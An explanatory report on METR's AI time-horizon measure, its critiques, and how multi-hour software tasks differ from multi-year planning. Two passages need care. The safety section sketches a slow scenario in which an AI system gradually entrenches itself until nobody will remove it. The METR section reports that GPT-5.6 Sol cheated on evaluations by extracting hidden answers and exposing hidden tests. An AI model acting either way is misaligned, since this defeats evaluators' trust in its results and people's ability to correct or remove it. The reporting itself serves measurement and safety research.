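# Multi-hour task horizons and multi-year strategic planning in AI systems

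## Two ways to measure how long a task is

A task can be long because it takes many hours of work or because a long time passes before it ends. For example, two jobs might each need sixteen hours of a skilled person's attention. A programmer has to make an old piece of software run faster without changing what it does, and automatic tests check every version she produces. She starts on Monday morning and finishes on Tuesday evening. The director of a small medical charity has to open a second clinic. The important decisions (where to put it, whom to hire as manager, how much to borrow, when to open) also take her sixteen hours, but she makes them in sittings of about an hour, about ten weeks apart, so the last comes three years after the first.

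Labour time is the number of hours of work that a person would need to do a task, and by that measure the two jobs are equal. Calendar time is the time that passes in the world between the start and the end of a plan, waiting included: two days for the programmer, three years for the director. (Builders and nurses put many more hours into the clinic. The sixteen are the planner's own.)

Most of the evidence about long tasks in artificial intelligence uses labour time. The best-known measure is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. The horizon has been doubling every few months. It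 measures labour time, though readers easily take it for calendar time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon is not the length of time that a system can act on its own, and AI systems typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

Labour time and calendar time are easy to confuse because both are measured in weeks and months. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, estimates that if the length of tasks AI systems can complete keeps doubling every six or seven months, they will complete week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. His week is forty hours of labour and his month is four such weeks, whereas a calendar month of thirty days has 720 hours. METR counts 167 working hours to a month, so three years of full-time work come to about 6,000 hours, and the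 director's decisions take less than 0.3% of that. Judged by labour time alone, a system that can do the programmer's job half the time should manage the director's about as often, but it is unclear whether it would. METR finds the phrase "a 3-year time horizon" hard to interpret even for full-time work. It could mean that the system replaces a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it does the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, so results on them can't show which interpretation is right.

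Working faster shortens the programmer's two days but does little to shorten the director's three years, which are mostly waiting. METR's evaluations show the same effect on a smaller scale. Evaluating one model involves about 1,000 runs, which should take a day or so, but METR needs at least one to two weeks of calendar time because equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and human reviewers have to check suspicious results.

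The director's sixteen one-hour sittings make up a single task, because what she decides in the ninth depends on the eight before it and on what has happened since. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out, but nobody could share out the director's sittings in that way.

A third quantity is the feedback delay, the calendar time between a decision and the first evidence of whether it was right. The programmer waits perhaps a minute for her tests. The director waits more than two years after choosing a site, until some months after the clinic opens, to learn whether it was a good one. Long plans can have short delays, as when a baker who keeps a shop for three years learns every evening how much bread she sold. Someone can also choose a pension fund in an afternoon and find out decades later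 whether it was a good one. Each decision has its own delay, so one plan usually contains many different delays.

### What a plan over years adds

A multi-year plan is a course of action whose result shows only after years. It differs from a long software task because feedback is sparse and late, the outcome depends on events and people outside the planner's control, those people react, and the planner has to revise the plan repeatedly.

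The effect of feedback is easy to underrate. Suppose that each of the director's sixteen decisions has a 95% chance of being right, that the decisions are independent and that the plan needs all of them. Her chance of success is 0.95 to the power of 16, about 44%. If a test immediately exposes every mistake and she gets one more try at each decision with the same odds, a decision fails only when both tries fail. That happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9975 to the power of 16, about 96%. Real plans survive some mistakes and real tests miss some, but quick feedback plainly accounts for a good deal of the success that one might otherwise credit to foresight. The director's evidence is also harder to interpret when it does come. If few patients turn up, the cause may be the site, the manager or a change to the bus route. Lee notes that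 people may not even agree, once a task is complete, on whether someone did it well. METR avoids this difficulty by using verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly and reliably.

Outside events hardly affect the programmer. She has everything she needs, and her code doesn't change overnight. Over three years, the director faces rising building costs, a new licensing rule, and perhaps an epidemic. She can try to predict such events, or she can keep money in reserve and delay commitments until she knows more. A good planner probably does some of both. Luck also matters more for the director and can make a sound plan fail or a poor one succeed, so the final result is weak evidence of how good the planning was.

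People, unlike weather and interest rates, respond to the plan itself. The landowner who hears that the charity needs his plot raises the price, a rival clinic extends its hours, and the first clinic's staff wonder what the second will do to their jobs. The director has to guess at these responses before she acts, while the others guess at hers. The standard measurements are least useful here. METR points out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the whole method, quotes METR's researchers as saying that none of their tasks involved dealing with other autonomous agents, and that they thought coordinating or competing with others would probably make tasks harder. The researchers also acknowledged that few of their tasks demand careful use of a limited resource, such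 as the director's loan.

Re-planning means revising the remaining steps of a plan when new information arrives. Programmers do it constantly. METR describes a typical task of several hours as repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals new problems. But the programmer's goal stays the same, because she has to pass the same tests throughout. In the clinic's second year, the charity loses a donor, the manager resigns, and the board decides it would rather have a mobile clinic. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and goals change as people work. The director then has to judge which changes call for a new plan. If she revises the plan at every piece of news, the clinic will never open, but if she never revises it, she will build the clinic the town needed three years ago. She also has to remember why she made her earlier decisions so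 that she can tell which ones still apply.

These are differences of degree. A large software project has users who change their minds. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to METR's graph partly because software engineers may oversee projects that last months or years. Nothing so far shows that an AI system would do worse than the director. People are often bad at plans of this kind, and it is hard to tell good planners from lucky ones. Lee gives this difficulty in judging human workers as one reason why it is hard to measure AI systems on such work.

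### Agents, context windows and notes

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, similarly defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions is called a harness. If an agent took over the programmer's job, the model would write a request to open a file, and the harness would open it and return its contents. The model would then write a change, request a test run, receive the results and continue until it judged the work complete or used up its allowance. Results depend on the harness as well as the model. Before a full measurement, METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses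 a harness (METR calls it a "scaffold") to suit the model, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability.

The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. What a model learned in training ordinarily doesn't change while it works, so anything it needs to know about a particular job has to be in the window. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the window includes every message, every file the agent reads and the output of every command. It fills up fast, and Anthropic warns users that performance gets worse as it does. Part of the reason is that these models relate each token (a word or a piece of one) to every other token, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Models have also seen more short texts than long ones in training. The decline is gradual, and Anthropic expects it to affect windows of every size for the foreseeable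 future.

Harnesses deal with a full context window in several ways. In compaction, the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary in a new window. Claude Code keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops repetitive output, and carries over the five files it used most recently. A lead agent can also hand a subtask to a second agent with its own window, which may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Or the agent can write notes to a memory file that remains when its context is cleared. In Anthropic's example, Claude played *Pokémon* and kept maps, notes on which attacks worked, and a tally over more than a thousand steps of how far it had trained one creature towards a target level. After each reset, it read these notes and continued playing.

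An agent that worked for months would have to depend on such notes, because its messages and documents would exceed its context window many times over and each new window would start without them. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts on a software project, each with no memory of the previous shift, and describes steady progress across many windows as an unsolved problem. InfoQ (2026) quotes the practitioner Artem Bredikhin as saying that "every new context window is amnesia". The remedies he praised were a written list of features, compulsory tests, work saved in small steps and a start-up script that lets every session start from a working program.

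Those remedies suit software especially well because a new session can run the program and its tests to recover much of the project's state. An agent planning a clinic can't test a half-built one to see whether the site was a good choice. It would have only its notes and whatever records it could find, and the long feedback delay makes good notes harder to write. Anthropic warns that a summary can drop details whose importance appears only later. The agent soon discovers the loss if the detail matters at the next test run, but a remark the landowner made in the first month may turn out to matter two years later, and the agent would have had to guess its importance when writing its notes. A harness can reduce this problem by saving the complete record for the agent to search, though the agent must still know what to look for.

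### Why the question matters for safety

In some scenarios, AI systems could do grave harm quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. The magazine calls the view that a government overthrow could come that soon an outlier. In slower scenarios, an AI system that many firms or ministries rely on gains permissions, money and trust in steps too small for anyone to resist, until no one is willing to accept the disruption of removing it. A system that set out to secure such a position would have to pursue that goal for years, through elections, new managers and rival products, and anticipate how people would react once they noticed. The usual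 evidence of rising autonomy is measured in hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents had a 46% success rate in October 2026, up from 23% in March, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. If skill at long plans grows out of skill at long tasks, such figures give early warning of the slow scenarios. If it does not, someone has to measure long planning directly. Even if AI systems are weak at long plans, the fast scenarios remain possible, and people could come to depend on a system that had planned nothing.

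The evidence comes from METR's measurements, an eleven-day software port, a welfare reform that lasted more than a decade, simulated businesses that agents ran for a year or for 500 days, and real shops that agents managed. The report also covers an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman about predicting distant events, the problem of training a system on outcomes that arrive late, and a forecast in which the AI Futures Project extends the trend from hours to years.

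## METR's time horizon and how it is calculated

Test scores are a poor way to compare AI models over several years, because each test has its own scale and the best models soon get nearly everything on it right. METR's researchers wanted a unit that would stay useful after models had mastered any single test, so they chose the time a person needs to do the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this unit to place OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on the same scale as its o3, from 2025.

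### From tasks to a curve

The method needs tasks of very different lengths, and the 2025 suite had 170 of them. Sixty-six are single steps that take a developer one to thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, METR's collection of programming, machine-learning and security problems that last from a minute to thirty hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. In one nine-minute task, the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must make a program for testing stock trades run up to thirty times faster without losing any functions. A program scores every answer. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

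METR then measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and records their screens. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n completion times), so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If nobody has succeeded at a task, or nobody has tried it, a researcher estimates its length. In January 2026, METR had timed people on 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

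Each AI agent attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. The formula that METR's Alexander Barry gives in a note of March 2026 for METR can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task. The fitting program chooses h and β for each model to make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the fit uses the logarithm of human time, only the ratio of t to h matters, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from eight to sixteen.

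Some tasks are near copies of each other, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR groups them into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four separate tasks. METR estimates the margin of error by redrawing the families, tasks and attempts at random many times, refitting the curve each time, and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

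### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Four engineers try a programming task. Three finish, in two, four and eight hours, and the fourth gives up, so that attempt doesn't count. The task's length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is four hours. (The ordinary average would be four hours and forty minutes.) Two more tasks, timed the same way, have lengths of one hour and sixteen hours. An AI agent then attempts each task ten times. It succeeds eight times on the one-hour task, five times on the four-hour task and twice on the sixteen-hour task.

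The odds of success, meaning successes per failure, are therefore 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Each time the task gets four times longer, the odds fall to a quarter of their previous value, so a curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 passes through all three points. The agent's 50% horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour.

The 80% horizon is so much shorter because success declines slowly as tasks get longer. The odds of success at 80% are four times the odds at 50%. When β is 1, halving a task's length doubles the odds, so reaching 80% takes two halvings. The gap is wider when the curve is flatter. If β were 0.5, each halving would multiply the odds by only 1.4, so reaching 80% would take four halvings and the 80% horizon would be fifteen minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

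In the 2025 data, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose first figures were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

A few careless mistakes on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, so strictly better results can produce a lower headline figure. Barry took the data for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and counted every attempt on a task shorter than fifteen minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from twelve hours to nine because the fitted curve became steeper.

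A 50% horizon also doesn't show how likely a model is to succeed at a particular task, which matters to anyone deciding whether to delegate it. In METR's analysis of tasks of ninety minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across many models. A model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas a fitted curve with independent attempts would predict about 60%. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

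### The figures from 2019 to mid-2026

METR has revised its figures several times, so a quoted value often makes sense only with its date. For o3 alone it has published 94, 110 and 121 minutes. The most important revision, on 3 March 2026, corrected a mistake in the fitting program, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Aigazine reported about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 before the correction, and METR's figure afterwards was 11 hours 59 minutes.

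| Model and year | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | wide | before |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 (2025) | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | before |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | before |
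| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 h | unreliable above 16 h | after |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h | 5 to 40 h for the lowest value | after |

The GPT-2 figure comes from the 2025 paper, the next five rows from the January 2026 release, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 from Lee. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026, together with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The method can find where a model's success rate crosses one half only if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails. No task in the suite is longer than thirty hours, and by May 2026 few were hard enough to make the strongest models fail. In November 2026 METR published tests of longer tasks and of judgement.

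METR (2026) had a different problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, but other evidence led it to believe that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

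The growth rate depends on the period and on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, give or take about a fifth. On the enlarged task suite, METR's January 2026 figures show a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, both before the correction. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of an early GPT-4 by 35%.

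### What the number does not mean

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, listed common misreadings of the time horizon in a January 2026 note for METR. The first is confusing the amount of human labour a model can replace with the time it can work alone. Another is treating the estimates as more precise than they are. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

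A horizon of a given number of hours also doesn't mean that people can delegate every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only at 98% success or more, especially where mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Marcus argues that the task suite looks exhausted only because METR measures the horizon at 50% success, and that requiring 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room for improvement. METR does publish 80% horizons, which have grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% ones. Kwa thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them, and METR has nothing close to that.

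The agent gets its instructions once and works without consulting a human until it submits an answer. The tasks need no prior knowledge of the project, and METR timed newcomers on them. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of prior knowledge on a handful of real repairs to one of METR's own programs. A person who maintained the program fixed one fault in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor took 81. Over the whole set, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a ten-hour horizon means ten hours of a capable newcomer's work. A director in her third year knows her own plan well, so an hour of her time may correspond to many hours of a newcomer's.

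METR's time horizon also applies mainly to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* covers nine existing tests, including maths contests, science questions, competitive programming and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons on the first three were roughly as long as those on the software suite. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter, apparently in part because the models clicked in the wrong place, but these horizons were growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every 3 months for one set of maths contests. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

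The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI models. In some domains this relationship is so weak that a time horizon makes no sense. In a test of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about clips under two minutes and 67% about videos of half an hour to an hour. At that rate of decline, its accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos longer than a thousand minutes. In a test of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, hardly predicted whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

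This assumption is a serious obstacle to extending the trend to multi-year plans. It holds well for METR's software tasks, where a longer task usually means more steps that can go wrong. But how hard it is to choose a site for a clinic may have little to do with the hour or so the choice takes. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, need skills that these tests mostly leave out.

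### Witkin's criticisms and METR's replies

Witkin starts from the weaknesses that METR itself listed. Besides the lack of contact with other agents, he stresses automatic scoring, which favours tasks with one checkable answer and little need for value judgements. He also notes that a single mistake rarely does lasting harm in METR's tasks. An agent that breaks a program can usually repair it, whereas a charity that signs a bad ten-year lease remains bound by it. METR's researchers had scored the longer tasks for "messiness" on sixteen factors, such as novelty and a changing environment. On the messier half of those tasks, no model in the original data exceeded a 30% success rate, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

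Kwa and colleagues agree that agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length. But they found that success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. METR has since added that scores drop substantially when people, instead of a program, judge an agent's work as a whole, so the absolute time horizon is probably too high for real work. None of this is evidence about mistakes that last for years, because even the messiest tasks in the suite end within thirty hours.

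Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from HCAST, and eleven of those 35 consisted of tasks with public solutions. Barry finds a smaller share, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the current suite. When he recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, most changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from four research tasks in RE-Bench, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter near the top of the range, which would make the small number of long tasks a bigger problem than contamination.

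Witkin's harshest criticism is of the human completion times. On his count, about three people timed each task, and many came from the professional network of METR's own staff. METR also paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it added bonuses for finishing fast. METR's researchers, however, believe the pay scheme led some people to guess or give up early, and that leaving out failed attempts makes the hard tasks look shorter than they are. Barry estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of three of the task's true length in 80% of cases, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. Because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, he thinks most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled. Correcting for this might cut the strongest models' horizons by around 30%, though he can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

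Kwa replies that none of these errors changes the trend much, because the tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length. A rough calculation supports him. If every horizon were ten times too long, the slope would stay the same, and models would reach any given length about two years later than the chart suggests, since ten is a little more than three doublings and each doubling takes 207 days. Kwa accepts one exception, which his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out. The human times for most of the long tasks are estimated rather than measured, so a consistent error in the estimates could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

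This kind of argument did not persuade Witkin. Replying to readers of Transformer, which published his critique, he said that the graph should not change anyone's mind, except for someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all. He thinks METR's follow-up on other domains doesn't help, because those tests also use estimated times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily on them.

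The trend's true slope seems to be above zero. To produce a rise from seconds to hours, errors in the human times would have to grow steadily and by a very large amount as tasks get longer, and nobody has shown errors like that. But Kwa's defence of the slope covers only the tasks in the suite. If real work is harder than the suite by a constant factor, the trend in real work has the same slope but starts later. If the gap widens as models improve, the trend in real work also has a shallower slope. METR says it doesn't know which is the case. Naam claims in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that research work inside OpenAI shows a widening gap.

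### Does the curve continue beyond a day?

Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth in METR's chart but ask whether equal steps on it mean equal gains. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the relationship and allowed each task to be easier or harder than its length suggests.

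Task difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range of task lengths, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods nearly agree for the strongest models. METR's attempts at flexible curves had not beaten its simpler fits, probably because it fitted a separate curve to each model, while Nguyen and Fithian fitted one shape for all models.

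Their result matters for multi-year plans because they see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue for tasks of more than thirty hours. Difficulty might level off again, so that a 300-hour task is hardly harder than a 30-hour one, or it might rise sharply. They also assume that the tasks represent real work, which Witkin disputes, so their analysis can't settle his objection.

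The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from METR's data that an agent's risk of failure per minute probably falls as a task goes on, which would make long plans more likely to succeed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve of success rate against task length can't support this conclusion, because no task appears in the suite at two different lengths. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all tasks are hard and have a 50% risk of failure in each hour, while the other half are easy and have a 10% risk. The agent then completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The risk appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, although it stays constant within each task.

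Repeated attempts at the same task show how much tasks of the same length differ from each other. When Zhao used them, the results for five leading models in METR's older data suggested that the risk of failure rises during a task, under assumptions that the data can't confirm. With the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The same results could also mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

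### Which of the four differences the suite could detect

The suite tests re-planning better than it tests the other three things that set a multi-year plan apart from a long software task, because agents have to notice when a fix hasn't worked and try something else. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and found that in 12 of them the agent mainly repeated actions that had already failed. This happened in only 2 of 32 failed runs by the later o1, although o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The goal in these tasks stays fixed, so the results don't measure how well an agent decides whether to change the goal itself.

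Late feedback is almost absent from the tasks, because an agent can normally run its program and look at the result. One RE-Bench task comes close, since the agent has to predict the best settings for a large training run after trying only much smaller ones. Failure there could show that the agent judges poorly without feedback. The researchers noticed that agents struggled where feedback was unclear, but a general weakness of this kind would be hard to detect in a success rate averaged over 228 tasks, most of which give quick feedback.

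Outside events are rare in the suite's tasks, since files and programs typically change only when the agent changes them. The tasks also include no people who react to the agent's plan. The closest equivalent is five tasks in which the agent must write code that can withstand an adversary. An agent that did not know how to respond when a donor withdrew or a landowner raised his price could still get the same time horizon as one that handled both well.

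## METR's November 2026 tests of longer tasks and judgement

METR acknowledged that even after it enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had too few tasks that the newest models failed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post published on 20 November, presents results from longer tasks and tests of judgement.

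### Longer tasks

METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR also added more open-ended tasks. The strongest models now have a time horizon of about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, slightly shorter than the four months in METR's earlier chart. Faisal takes both numbers from the news site The Information, so they are best read as rounded values. METR's margins of error for earlier models were very wide, and the margin for the working-week estimate may be just as wide.

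Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. If three professionals each worked through a 200-hour task, METR would have to pay for 600 hours of work. METR had already estimated the lengths of most of the long tasks in its January suite, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates too.

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the models' horizons and found that the confidence intervals widened by only 14%. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, so a forty-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, which might largely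 cancel out Barry's downward correction for exaggerated task lengths.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. At 3.6 months per doubling, even the factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given task length by little more than four months. The trend itself could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easier ones, and the horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data and has asked METR for it.

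None of these checks shows whether longer tasks are harder for models. In October, Nguyen and Fithian recommended publishing diagnostic plots of how difficulty changes with length when adding longer tasks to such a suite. Kinniment and colleagues included an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics and another on how they estimated difficulty.

### Two tests of judgement

In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of what AI systems can do. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming Berkeley professor, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

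Designing an evaluation takes judgement because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, and no program can check that decision. The designer also has to foresee how a model might score highly without having the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol did this on METR's own tasks in June, even though experienced people had written them.

The score of zero is striking, but it would mean more if people given the same instructions had scored higher. Researchers reject many of their colleagues' proposals, and a strict enough jury might reject every design by a capable newcomer. The philosophy test does include a human comparison, but someone has to decide which scores are right, and philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is.

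Missing background knowledge could partly explain the zero result. METR's staff know which evaluations they have tried and which questions their current ones leave open. A model that starts with only written instructions lacks most of this knowledge, as a new employee would in her first week. Prior knowledge made a large difference when METR timed repairs to one of its own programs. If missing background is the main problem, a system that had worked on one plan for two years might show much better judgement than these tests suggest, provided its notes had preserved what it learned.

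OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that poor judgement only partly explains why agents fail. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks in launching them, and 25% of tasks in writing code for inference and serving stacks (the software that runs a finished model for its users). Coding had the lowest success rate, although people usually think of code as easy to check. This code has to fit into a large existing system, so the agents may have lacked knowledge of the project more than judgement. The tasks may also have differed in length.

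### Why work without quick checks is harder to train and to score

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and its developers adjust it according to the reward that follows. A program can test code or check a numerical answer in seconds, so developers can repeat this process an enormous number of times. There is no such quick check for the choice of a new research direction. Nobody may know for months whether the choice was good, and by then it is hard to tell which decision led to the result.

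The research organisation Epoch AI found a matching pattern across several measures of AI progress. The three that showed a recent acceleration were mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, it had only about a year of earlier data for this test and could easily have missed a change. AI companies also targeted programming and mathematics, so part of the acceleration may reflect where they spent their effort. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

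People who build tests face the same obstacle. METR's staff had to score each proposed evaluation themselves, whereas a program can score a thousand attempts at a coding task overnight. A test that needs expert judges will usually have fewer attempts and a wider margin of error, and its results depend on who the judges are. Test builders are therefore tempted to choose tasks that a program can score. Like Witkin, Naam objects that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He says the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could do at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He also credits METR with understanding the gap and working to close it.

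Naam's comparison could miss real progress. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents and probably choose harder ones as the agents improve, which could keep the success rate constant. METR's suite avoids this problem because every model gets the same tasks, though those tasks are less like real work.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To find the horizon, METR needs a curve of the agent's improvement against its spending and an estimate of how much improvement people achieve with the same money.

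The measure is based on the assumption that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. METR uses a model of apple-picking to explain why running an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget a second time wouldn't double the gain. The agent can reach only some of the apples and picks those quickly, so a second run finds none left within reach. METR cites two earlier benchmarks, RE-Bench and PaperBench, in which agents were ahead of people at small budgets and behind them at large ones.

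METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Two prolific contributors estimated for METR that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% speedup, had taken them about 140 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the estimates because they were too low for the records the contributors had described. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

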